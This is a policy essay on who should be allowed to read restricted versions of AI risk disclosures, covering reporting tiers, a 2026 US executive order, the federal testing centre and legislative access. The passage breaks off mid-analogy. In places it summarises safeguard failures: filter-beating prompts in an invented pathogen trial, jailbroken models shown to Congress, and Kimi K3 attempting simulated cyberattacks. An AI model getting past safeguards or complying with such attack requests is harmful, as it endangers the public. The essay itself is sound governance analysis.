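# Who should read the full version of a restricted AI risk disclosure

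## What the full version contains and who might read it

A risk disclosure is a document in which an AI developer, or an outside body that tests the developer's models, describes something dangerous that a model can do, how sure the testers are, and what the developer has done in response. Developers and testers sometimes issue both a shortened or redacted summary for the public and a full version. The full version contains the details that the summary omits, and only selected people and bodies, called the restricted tier, may read it. Choosing these readers is hard because the details that let an outsider check a finding are often the same details that would help somebody misuse it.

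An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives al-Qaeda's anthrax programme as an example. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's deputy leader, started the programme after reading Western biomedical publications, and he copied methods from peer-reviewed journals. The group set up a crude laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out its plan for large-scale release. Atanda and colleagues conclude that such publications can supply a motive as well as a blueprint. The risk that publicity will draw people to a dangerous idea they might have overlooked is usually called an attention hazard. Removing the methods from a report does little to reduce that risk if the headline still publicises the idea.

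### The pathogen example

In an invented example of the split, a developer tests a new model before release. It recruits people with some training in biology and gives them tasks that stand in for the steps of making a pathogen. Half of them use the model and half use only the internet. The people with the model do much better on one step.

The public summary can report the trial's finding in a sentence or two. It can also state how confident the developer is and why, noting for example that the trial was small and the tasks only approximate laboratory work. It can then describe the developer's response, perhaps a higher risk rating and a new filter on biology questions. The full version adds the tasks, the participants' prompts, the scores for each step, and which safeguards failed and how. It also describes who can reach the model, through which product and with which filters switched on.

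These additions help a reader judge how serious the finding is. It is alarming if the step is one that stops most amateurs, but close to trivial if any biology student could manage it with a textbook. The same public sentence would fit both cases, so a reader needs the scores by step to tell them apart. Unfortunately, a would-be attacker could also use those scores to decide which part of the work to hand to the model.

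A public text can contain much less than this one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outside evaluators working inside an AI developer, distinguishes four levels of public reporting: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. It assumes that at every level the developer's staff see the full private findings before publication. It also describes a contract clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, provided the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. If the developer used this clause, the public would know, for example, that someone had tested the model for biological risk in March, but not the result.

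### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, set out a scheme for sorting this kind of material in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). The brief draws on expert discussions and the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the pathogen case.

| Tier | Readers | Main contents | In the pathogen example |
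|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general field, type of study, participants' expertise, headline results, limitations | A controlled trial found that the model helped with one step; the developer rates the risk as high |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, interpretation of results, techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Which step it was, the scores by step, and how the testers got the strongest answers |
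| Private | The developer and, where the information bears on their decisions, deployers, evaluators or national security bodies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | The prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the unpublished task set |

A threat model, in the table's second row, describes who might cause harm, by what means and along what path. The scheme has no single "full version" because what the public summary omits goes to two different sets of readers, and some of it is too sensitive even for the trusted networks.

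Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that wider circulation will not create an information or attention hazard. If there is doubt, it stays in its current tier. The brief gives no measure of "high confidence" and names nobody to judge it, so in practice whoever holds the information decides.

The sorting also depends on what the evaluation finds. Eight of the eighteen categories in the brief carry an asterisk, meaning the result may move them to another tier. Even a headline finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat. Some of the experts wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and a model without the ability leaves little to misuse. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially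 harmful material private and publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is a sensible guard against misuse, but it gives the public the least evidence in the most alarming cases, which is where it matters most who is in the restricted tier.

The scheme allows details of a specific vulnerability to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. This works for a prompt that slips past a filter, because the developer can repair the filter, but it works less well for the knowledge that models of a certain strength help with a certain laboratory step, because a patch can't remove that knowledge.

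Many of the experts wanted developers to publish the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, because a score means little to a reader who does not know how hard the testers tried. The Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus for that and reserved the techniques for the trusted networks. It suggested that developers could still publish the hours spent and the general approach.

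### One secret file or several

The trusted networks in that scheme include different kinds of readers, who probably don't all need the same document. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants supported sharing high-level insights broadly and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some also argued for different threat models for different audiences, based on each reader's security clearance or legal mandate.

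In the pathogen example, a health agency would get the class of disease and the likely warning signs. Another developer would get the type of question that got past the safeguards. A legislative committee would get the estimated risk, the uncertainty around it, and the name of whoever decided to release the model. No one outside the developer would need the whole file, and a leak from one reader would expose only that reader's part. However, no outsider could check the parts against each other.

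Some workshop participants held this view, and Jackson and colleagues list the design of such a regime among the problems that still need research. Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model (which steps lead to harm, and how they connect) is often more useful to share than the numbers attached to each step, which may be more sensitive. In its brief, however, the Forum would keep a fully specified threat model mostly private, even within trusted networks, when the potential harm is very large. The participants' suggestion seems right for cyberattacks, where public catalogues of attackers' steps already exist, but for a pathogen the list of steps may itself be dangerous.

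### Reading a disclosure and using a model

Permission to read a disclosure is separate from permission to use the model it describes, though people often confuse the two. A bank may get early use of a model to look for flaws in its own software without ever seeing the developer's evaluation report, and a legislator might read the report without ever using the model.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 mainly concerns the use of AI models. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reported that sharing under the order is voluntary and covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the government may have such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, under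 confidentiality and nondisclosure protections. A trusted partner is an organisation that the developer and the government select for early access to a restricted model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for selecting these partners.

In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who claimed that the administration had taken over from developers in deciding who gets the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the framework that should settle such questions was still unpublished in mid-October.

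Very little of this determines who may read an evaluation report. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the government may share its assessments of models with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which is a vague criterion. The order applies to models based on their cyber capability, so the pathogen finding alone would not bring a model under it. Government testing for biological risk depends on voluntary agreements between developers and the US centre CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these agreements as covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release.

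*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats non-public information about a model as a separate category, which covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures. A developer can disclose each of these at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. Without this information, an evaluator who sees the model fail to answer a dangerous question may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction in its system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. A developer can monitor and close an account that gives access to the model, but cannot recall a document once a reader has copied it.

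### Why an author withholds

An author may black out a passage to prevent misuse, protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment. More than one reason often applies to the same item. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, would keep training data private because of misuse risks, "proprietary concerns" and attention hazards. These reasons need to be separated because each implies a different list of readers.

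If a developer restricts the full version to prevent misuse, it can share the text with anyone who will neither build a weapon nor let it leak, which may include a rival developer as well as a government ministry. If the developer is protecting a trade secret, such as a test set that took a year to build, rivals are the main readers to keep out, and a university biologist who isn't a competitor can safely read it.

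A developer might also choose readers to avoid embarrassment, including friendly ones and leaving out critics, but that does not justify restricting the disclosure. Suppose the pathogen trial showed that the developer's own filter had failed for months, or that the results arrived after the release. Publishing the prompts that beat the filter would be dangerous, but publishing the dates would not, so a redaction that covers both protects the developer's reputation as well as the public. The developer may have reasons other than vanity for hiding the dates. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe asked what would protect a company from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before it had a remedy, and suggested safe-harbour rules, which shield those who disclose in good faith.

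Outsiders can rarely prove why a developer redacted something, and developers have kept much of the discretion over what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework whose developer "aims" to share relevant information with governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The developer decides what that information includes and has not committed to publishing its evaluation reports on deployed models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, would have evaluators record which audiences received results at each stage, what legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and how they handle "file-drawer" risks, meaning results that are never released. If evaluators filled in those fields honestly, readers could at least see what reason they gave for withholding something.

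### Five groups and four tests

Five groups have a plausible claim to read the full version:

- **Government staff with security clearances.** A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may read classified information. The need-to-know rule then limits that person to what their duties require. Some of these staff work at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026).
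- **Legislators**, who write the law and oversee the agencies.
- **Independent researchers**, meaning academics and nonprofit researchers who work for neither the developer nor the government. Those without a clearance could sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a reader may repeat, or pass through a vetting scheme, which sets published criteria and a procedure for admitting such readers.
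- **Foreign governments**, whose populations a pathogen would also reach.
- **Rival AI developers**, whose own models may have the same weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks include researchers, other developers and "relevant" government agencies. Legislators are not listed, and it is unclear whether "relevant" agencies can be foreign.

The first of four questions for comparing the groups is whether the reader can act on the details. A rival developer can test its own model for the same flaw, and a health agency can prepare for an outbreak. A reader who can do nothing with the prompts adds to the risk of a leak and needs another reason to see them.

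Readers of the full version should be able to judge its details. In the pathogen case, they need to know enough biology to tell whether the step matters and enough about AI to tell whether the testers tested the model rigorously. Workshop participants considered people with both kinds of knowledge very rare, so a high rank or a clearance doesn't guarantee that someone can judge the details.

Whether a reader can keep the details confidential depends partly on their legal duties, how securely they can store the document, and how many people will handle it.

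Another test is whether the reader can speak independently of the author, which may be a developer or a government agency. Someone has to be able to warn the public about a misleading summary without asking its author for permission. This conflicts with secrecy, since a broadly worded contract that stops a researcher from repeating the prompts can also stop her from warning that the summary understates the finding. One reader need not pass all four tests. An agency that can act on the pathogen finding and a biologist who is free to dispute it could each hold a different part of the file.

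## The case for admitting only government staff

The first argument for admitting only government staff is that they can do more than other readers about what they learn. Suppose the full version of the pathogen finding shows that a particular style of question gets past the biology filter. A university biologist can check the claim and write to the developer, but a government can also warn its health agencies, ask its intelligence services whether anyone has been trying to make that pathogen, and press the developer to withdraw the model. It can do these things quietly, so that its response doesn't reveal the weakness.

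The US government acted quickly in June 2026. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. No legislator or professor has the power to issue such an order. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, presents the episode as an example of erratic government, which it may also be.

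Officials may also know things that change what a finding means. If a model helps with one step of making a pathogen, the urgency depends partly on whether some group is stuck at that step, which an intelligence agency may know. The agency often can't tell the developer. CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University) points out that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal classified sources or methods. The developer therefore has to share the finding with officials instead. CSET also describes work by the Commerce Department's testing centre and the national laboratories on evaluations that use classified datasets to judge chemical and biological risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. An outsider without a clearance could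 not write or mark these tests.

Government staff already have secure rooms, separate networks and background checks for protecting secrets. An official who leaks classified information can go to prison, and federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work. A researcher who breaks a nondisclosure agreement will usually face a lawsuit at worst. However, a developer's report does not become classified merely because an official has read it, so the heaviest penalties may not apply until the government classifies the contents.

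Supporters also argue that after an attack, voters and congressional committees will ask what the government knew, not what an outside biologist knew. They think the officials who must answer for the outcome should decide who else learns the details, and that giving access to each additional reader must be worth the added risk of a leak.

### Confidential reporting to AI safety institutes

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, worked out what a restricted disclosure might contain. A pre-mitigation model has no safeguards. The post-mitigation model is the one customers get, trained to refuse dangerous requests and often equipped with filters. Tests of the pre-mitigation model help estimate the harm possible if somebody steals the model or breaks its safeguards, while tests of the post-mitigation model show how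 well the safeguards hold.

A small experiment in the paper illustrates why both sets of results matter. Bowen and colleagues had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated four models' knowledge by asking them roughly 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, at 70 to 75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Somebody who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two equally risky. The sample of 39 requests is small, and newer models have since replaced all four, but the reason for wanting both results doesn't depend on the exact values.

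Under the proposal, when full publication would be dangerous, developers would give their complete methods and results to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute. That body would write a public summary for the developer to include in the model's documentation. The public would at least learn whether the model had crossed a stated danger threshold. Bowen and colleagues would also require developers to let government agencies test the pre-mitigation model directly, so that the agencies would not have to rely on the developer's report.

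The best feature of this plan is that a government institute would write the public account instead of the developer. When Meta released Llama 3.1, its public statement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers was one sentence reporting no meaningful uplift (extra help to a malicious user). Bowen and colleagues could not tell from it whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. An institute with the full results could have specified this in one sentence, and it has no product to sell. This assumes that the institute is allowed to publish what it writes.

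CSET proposes a looser arrangement, in which a government body such as the testing centre or the export-control bureau receives sensitive information and passes it to whoever can use it. If an outside evaluator found that a model had become much better at hacking, this body could alert the Department of Homeland Security. CSET gives two reasons for a confidential route. Companies may withhold results that would help competitors or hurt their own reputation, and the government may want to keep rivals uncertain about the newest capabilities while it prepares a response.

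Both proposals support a government channel, but neither justifies admitting *only* officials, so that restriction needs a separate argument. CSET would also have developers publish enough evidence for outside experts to judge whether they are following their own safety frameworks, and it warns that too much government secrecy could cause international mistrust.

Part of the case for admitting only government staff might be that secrecy keeps tests of AI models accurate. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the Commerce centre. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests the models have never seen, because models learn widely circulated tests and then score too well on them. This is a good reason to keep test questions from developers,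 even if the questions are harmless. But the government did not develop DualChem alone, since Scale is a private company and experts outside government wrote and reviewed the questions.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The nearest thing to a government-only tier in US policy is the order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The arrangement has four steps:

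1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, which means a secret procedure for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The process yields a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
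3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get it, on terms that cover insider risk and intellectual property as well as secrecy.

Earlier drafts of the executive order gave the government 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The scheme is voluntary, but A&O Shearman expects that developers may feel obliged to join because staying out could harm their reputations and bring extra scrutiny.

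The order governs access to models, but the government may also receive evaluation reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that developers who take part may face probing questions about their training data and the results of red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Those results make up much of the full version of a risk disclosure.

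The order is less clear about what information leaves the government again. Its phrase about sharing assessments "as appropriate" comes just before the sentence that gives the NSA director the power of determination. In a letter that his office published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took this to mean that the director also decides when to share. One could equally read the sentence about the director as covering only which models qualify. Under either reading, an official decides whether anyone outside the government sees the result, and no outsider can appeal.

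The Congressional Research Service lists other gaps in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new funding, and leaves out any major developer that declines to take part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to see the unpublished framework (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The order does not cover the pathogen finding, which would go to the Commerce Department's centre at NIST, the standards agency. The centre leads *unclassified* evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The centre is the place to look for how a government-only channel works in practice.

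### How the centre stopped publishing evaluations

In early May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, was expanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

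On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

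That is a reasonable argument for withholding working attack code or a list of questions that get past a filter, but a weaker one for withholding headline results, which the Frontier Model Forum's scheme would normally put in the public tier.

The pause wasn't total either. In July NIST (2026) released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A week later, the UK AISI and CAISI released a joint British and American study of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off. The testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards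 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Announcing that a soon-to-be downloadable model will attempt cyberattacks on request surely risks drawing the attention of people who would misuse it. The administration may have judged, perhaps rightly, that warning defenders was worth that risk. But the same reasoning would apply to many findings about American models. The administration seems to have chosen what to publish at least partly by which country's products it would make look bad, though nobody outside can prove that.

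The centre may now be publishing less even about Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study both and publish evaluations as appropriate.

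By November the centre had a new name, CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director. The administration had hired and fired one within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that an arrangement was under way for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

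The centre still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote that it had stopped. Besides the July reports and DualChem, it released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and asked for public comments by 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Outsiders can therefore still dispute some of the centre's methods, but none of these documents is an evaluation of a new American model.

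### What California and New York send to officials

Two states have laws that designate official recipients for AI risk information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days. California exempts these submissions from its public records law.

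SB 53 has a separate rule for the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Office of Emergency Services does not automatically receive a copy.

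New York's legislature initially sought broader government access. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general or the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also seems to adopt California's approach to redactions and the retained copy, though anyone who must comply should check the enacted wording on both points.

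These laws are weaker than a government-only tier in one respect, because the named office mostly reads summaries. European regulators, by contrast, have the power to test models themselves. The duty to keep the unredacted text may be the more useful part of these laws. If a public summary later looks wrong, there is an original to compare it with, and the developer will already have had to explain its redactions.

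### Staff, politics and the missing second reader

The most practical objection to a government-only tier is that the government may not have enough people who can understand the file. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the three agencies behind the classified benchmarks, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. It says the NSA has largely escaped steep cuts but went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. It also says the Treasury, which seems to have ended up in the lead, lacks the expertise for the job. Thirty days is a short time for a depleted team to test a model, argue with the developer about the results and agree on a fix.

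A supporter can reply that governments can pool experts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Together they should cover both the biology and the computing in the pathogen case. More money would also help, and governments should try increasing the budget before they let in professors. This reply seems right about the long run, but it does little for a finding that arrives this winter. If the agencies fill the gap with contractors, they have already admitted outsiders without published criteria.

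Security is also a weaker argument than it looks. Several federal officials have publicly said they worry that early access to unreleased models would make the government a target for foreign spies, according to The Next Web. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about gathering sensitive model details in federal systems. A break-in at the agency that collects every developer's full versions could expose all of them at once, whereas a leak at one developer exposes only that developer's secrets. Splitting the files between agencies would reduce the damage but make it harder for the agencies to compare models.

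Political interference is harder to deal with. The chain of command that lets the executive act at once also lets it stop a report at once, and in June it apparently did so without publishing an order or explanation. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI czar, reportedly helped persuade the president to hold back the first version of the executive order, then dropped his opposition once the review window was cut to 30 days. If a former official can help hold back an order, he might also be able to help hold back an inconvenient finding.

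Defenders of the executive can fairly reply that somebody elected should be in charge of dangerous information, and that a testing centre answerable to nobody would be worse. A government body can still publish its findings, as UK AISI did in July 2026 with its cyber test results for open-weight models. The Brennan Center proposes that Congress fix the problem by creating and funding an independent testing authority, whose staff would still be government staff. So this objection applies more to the current American arrangement than to the principle of admitting only government staff.

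The objection that there is no second reader outside government is more serious, because better funding and better leaders would not remove it. The agency's analysts might decide that the step in the pathogen trial is trivial because textbooks describe it, when a biologist who had tried it might know that most beginners fail at it for months. Or the analysts might get it right, and an appointee might change "high" to "moderate" before the summary goes out. In both cases the public would read a confident sentence, and everyone who could correct it would work for the same government. An official who objects can go to an inspector general or to Congress, but may suffer for it. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press about the centre did so anonymously, to protect staff who are still there.

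Supporters can point to some checks that do not require outside readers. Agencies disagree with one another, and the Energy Department's scientists have no obvious reason to cover for the NSA's. This helps catch honest mistakes, but it helps much less against an instruction from the White House, which binds every agency. In the Kimi K3 study, a British team worked on the same tests and could have objected publicly if the Americans had changed the results. That is a good check, but it requires admitting a foreign government.

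The strongest reply is that nobody can recall a leaked recipe, whereas a later government can correct a mistaken finding. But mistaken findings are not always easy to correct. In the pathogen case, a developer told that the risk is "moderate" may release the model, and an attack made possible by that release is as irreversible as one made possible by a leak.

Jake Taylor, who set up the Commerce Department's centre and now runs an AI company, disagrees with the supporters of secrecy. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for public benchmarks that outsiders can interpret, because AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Making benchmarks public conflicts with Fenkell's worry about models learning the test. An agency could partly meet both concerns by publishing how it tests and scores while withholding the questions, but outsiders would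 still have to trust that it had reported the scores correctly. An outside reader could catch a changed rating by seeing the analysts' original rating and their reasons for it, without the prompts that beat the filter.

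## The case for admitting legislators

A legislator could serve as an outside reader, since legislators work for neither the developer nor the testing agency. A committee that had seen the analysts' original rating could demand to know who lowered it.

The wider argument is that legislators need the full version to do their jobs, which are to write the law on AI, fund the bodies that test models, and oversee the executive. A summary written by the executive is weak evidence for judging it, because the executive chose what to leave out. The summary can also mislead legislators when they write laws and set budgets. Suppose the public summary of the pathogen finding mentions a new filter on biology questions, while the full version shows that testers got round it in an afternoon. Legislators who had read only the summary might pass a law requiring every developer to install a filter that doesn't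 work. A committee setting the testing centre's budget would also want to know whether the trial was small for lack of money.

Besides the original rating, legislators mostly need the dates, the size of the trial and any disagreement among the analysts, and little of that would help an attacker. The scores for each step are harder to share safely, but a committee could be told that one step stops most beginners without being told which one.

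Legislators sometimes have to oversee secret work. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of a hearing held two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, promised to watch closely how the cybersecurity agency CISA carried out its part of the order. But his subcommittee can't judge the order's classified benchmarking from the published text.

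### How access works in Congress

Congress has detailed rules for reading government secrets. The table draws on two Congressional Research Service briefings for members of Congress, *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) and *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

| Reader | How they qualify | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | By holding office, with no clearance | Representatives take a secrecy oath once per Congress, while senators take none; committees control the material they hold |
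| Members' personal staff | Clearance and nondisclosure agreement | Normally two cleared staff per member; in the House, none may see the category that covers intelligence sources and methods |
| Committee staff | Clearance and nondisclosure agreement | The committee's chair decides which posts need a clearance and makes the request |
| Small leadership groups | By holding a particular leadership post | Four or eight people |
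| State legislators | Usually no route | Only a federal agency can sponsor a clearance, for someone doing federal work |

Members of Congress need no background check because the Constitution sets the conditions for their office, and only an amendment can add another. But they aren't entitled to read everything. According to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023), their access depends largely on their committee assignments, which party leaders control. A representative who wants to see House intelligence committee material must ask the chair, who consults the senior member of the other party and may grant full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing. The executive branch can ask the committee to limit access further. The House Armed Services Committee is more generous and lets any House member with a need to know ask to see its material.

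Small groups of legislators receive briefings on the most sensitive matters. The "Gang of Eight" consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee, and the president may tell only them about certain covert operations. The "Gang of Four" is just the four intelligence committee leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) describes Gang of Four briefings as usually oral, with no written record and no note-taking. For covert operations, the president must give both full committees access after 180 days or explain why not. The Gang of Four is a custom with no such deadline, so if an agency treated the pathogen finding as sensitive intelligence, it could brief those four members orally and tell no one else in Congress.

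These rules govern only classified material. A developer can show an unclassified evaluation report to any member, and a committee can subpoena the report.

### The briefings of spring 2026

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in two separate classified sessions, a committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). The sessions covered the companies' new models with strong hacking abilities, the danger to critical infrastructure such as water systems, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. At the time, Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because the model could quickly find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

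The aide listed topics, and both companies confirmed that they had briefed Congress regularly or recently. The committee's Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help Congress ask "the right questions". Nobody disclosed what the models had done in tests or whether the staff had found the companies' account convincing.

Members spoke more freely about another meeting that week. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI, meaning models with their safety limits removed or bypassed. Researchers from a counterterrorism centre showed members how such tools could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger told reporters afterwards that it was "very scary", and Ogles complained that most of it was "readily off the shelf", so a listener could at least ask them which tools they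 meant.

In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Ogles, Bennie Thompson (the committee's top Democrat) and Delia Ramirez (the cybersecurity subcommittee's top Democrat) missed it. They were among the members who might have pressed hardest. One attendee recalled that the questions were mostly about keeping America's lead in computing power and whether federal agencies were using Mythos. Committee Democrats were also asking for a classified briefing.

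Garbarino later told Punchbowl News about a demonstration in which Mythos, on instruction, found a flaw in a banking system and withdrew money from accounts, then fixed the flaw. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) repeated his remarks. A demonstration is a poor substitute for the full version of the disclosure, because the developer picks the task and the audience doesn't learn how often the model fails at it, how closely the target resembles a real bank's system, or what went wrong in the tests that the developer didn't show.

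### A state senator and the federal framework

Congress can at least ask for a briefing. *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026) is a California state senator's sworn account of federal secrecy. Becker signed it on 30 August for Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the unpublished framework for reviewing new models.

Becker had voted for SB 813, a bill then heading for its final votes. It would let the state designate private firms, nonprofits or academic groups to assess AI systems against safety standards, if developers chose to take part. The standards might cover hacking, how far a model can act on its own, and the removal of data or a model from its developer's control (exfiltration). The federal framework reportedly covered some of the same topics. Becker swore that no California legislator was allowed to read the federal rules, though the legislature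 had to decide whether to copy, add to or depart from them.

Becker cited press reports that federal officials thought federal law might override state AI laws, so the legislators also risked conflict with a document they couldn't see. The June order had given Anthropic about ninety minutes' notice. People in his district wanted to know whether there could be another such order and what the criteria would be, and he couldn't fully answer.

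Becker was supporting one side of a lawsuit. His complaint concerns a set of rules, not a dangerous finding, which seems to make the secrecy harder to defend. The government could tell a state legislature who takes part and what the reviewers look for without revealing thresholds or test questions. Publishing a threshold might help a developer stay just below it, and publishing the questions would spoil the test. The case for sending Becker the pathogen scores is much weaker because he has no secure federal channel for receiving the file and didn't ask for one, though a state's health agencies might need a warning.

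### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

Members of Congress had access to the full version of a disputed intelligence finding before they voted on war with Iraq. In September 2002, Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies finished a classified text of about 90 pages at the start of October and published an unclassified white paper a few days later. Congress authorised the use of force on 10 and 11 October.

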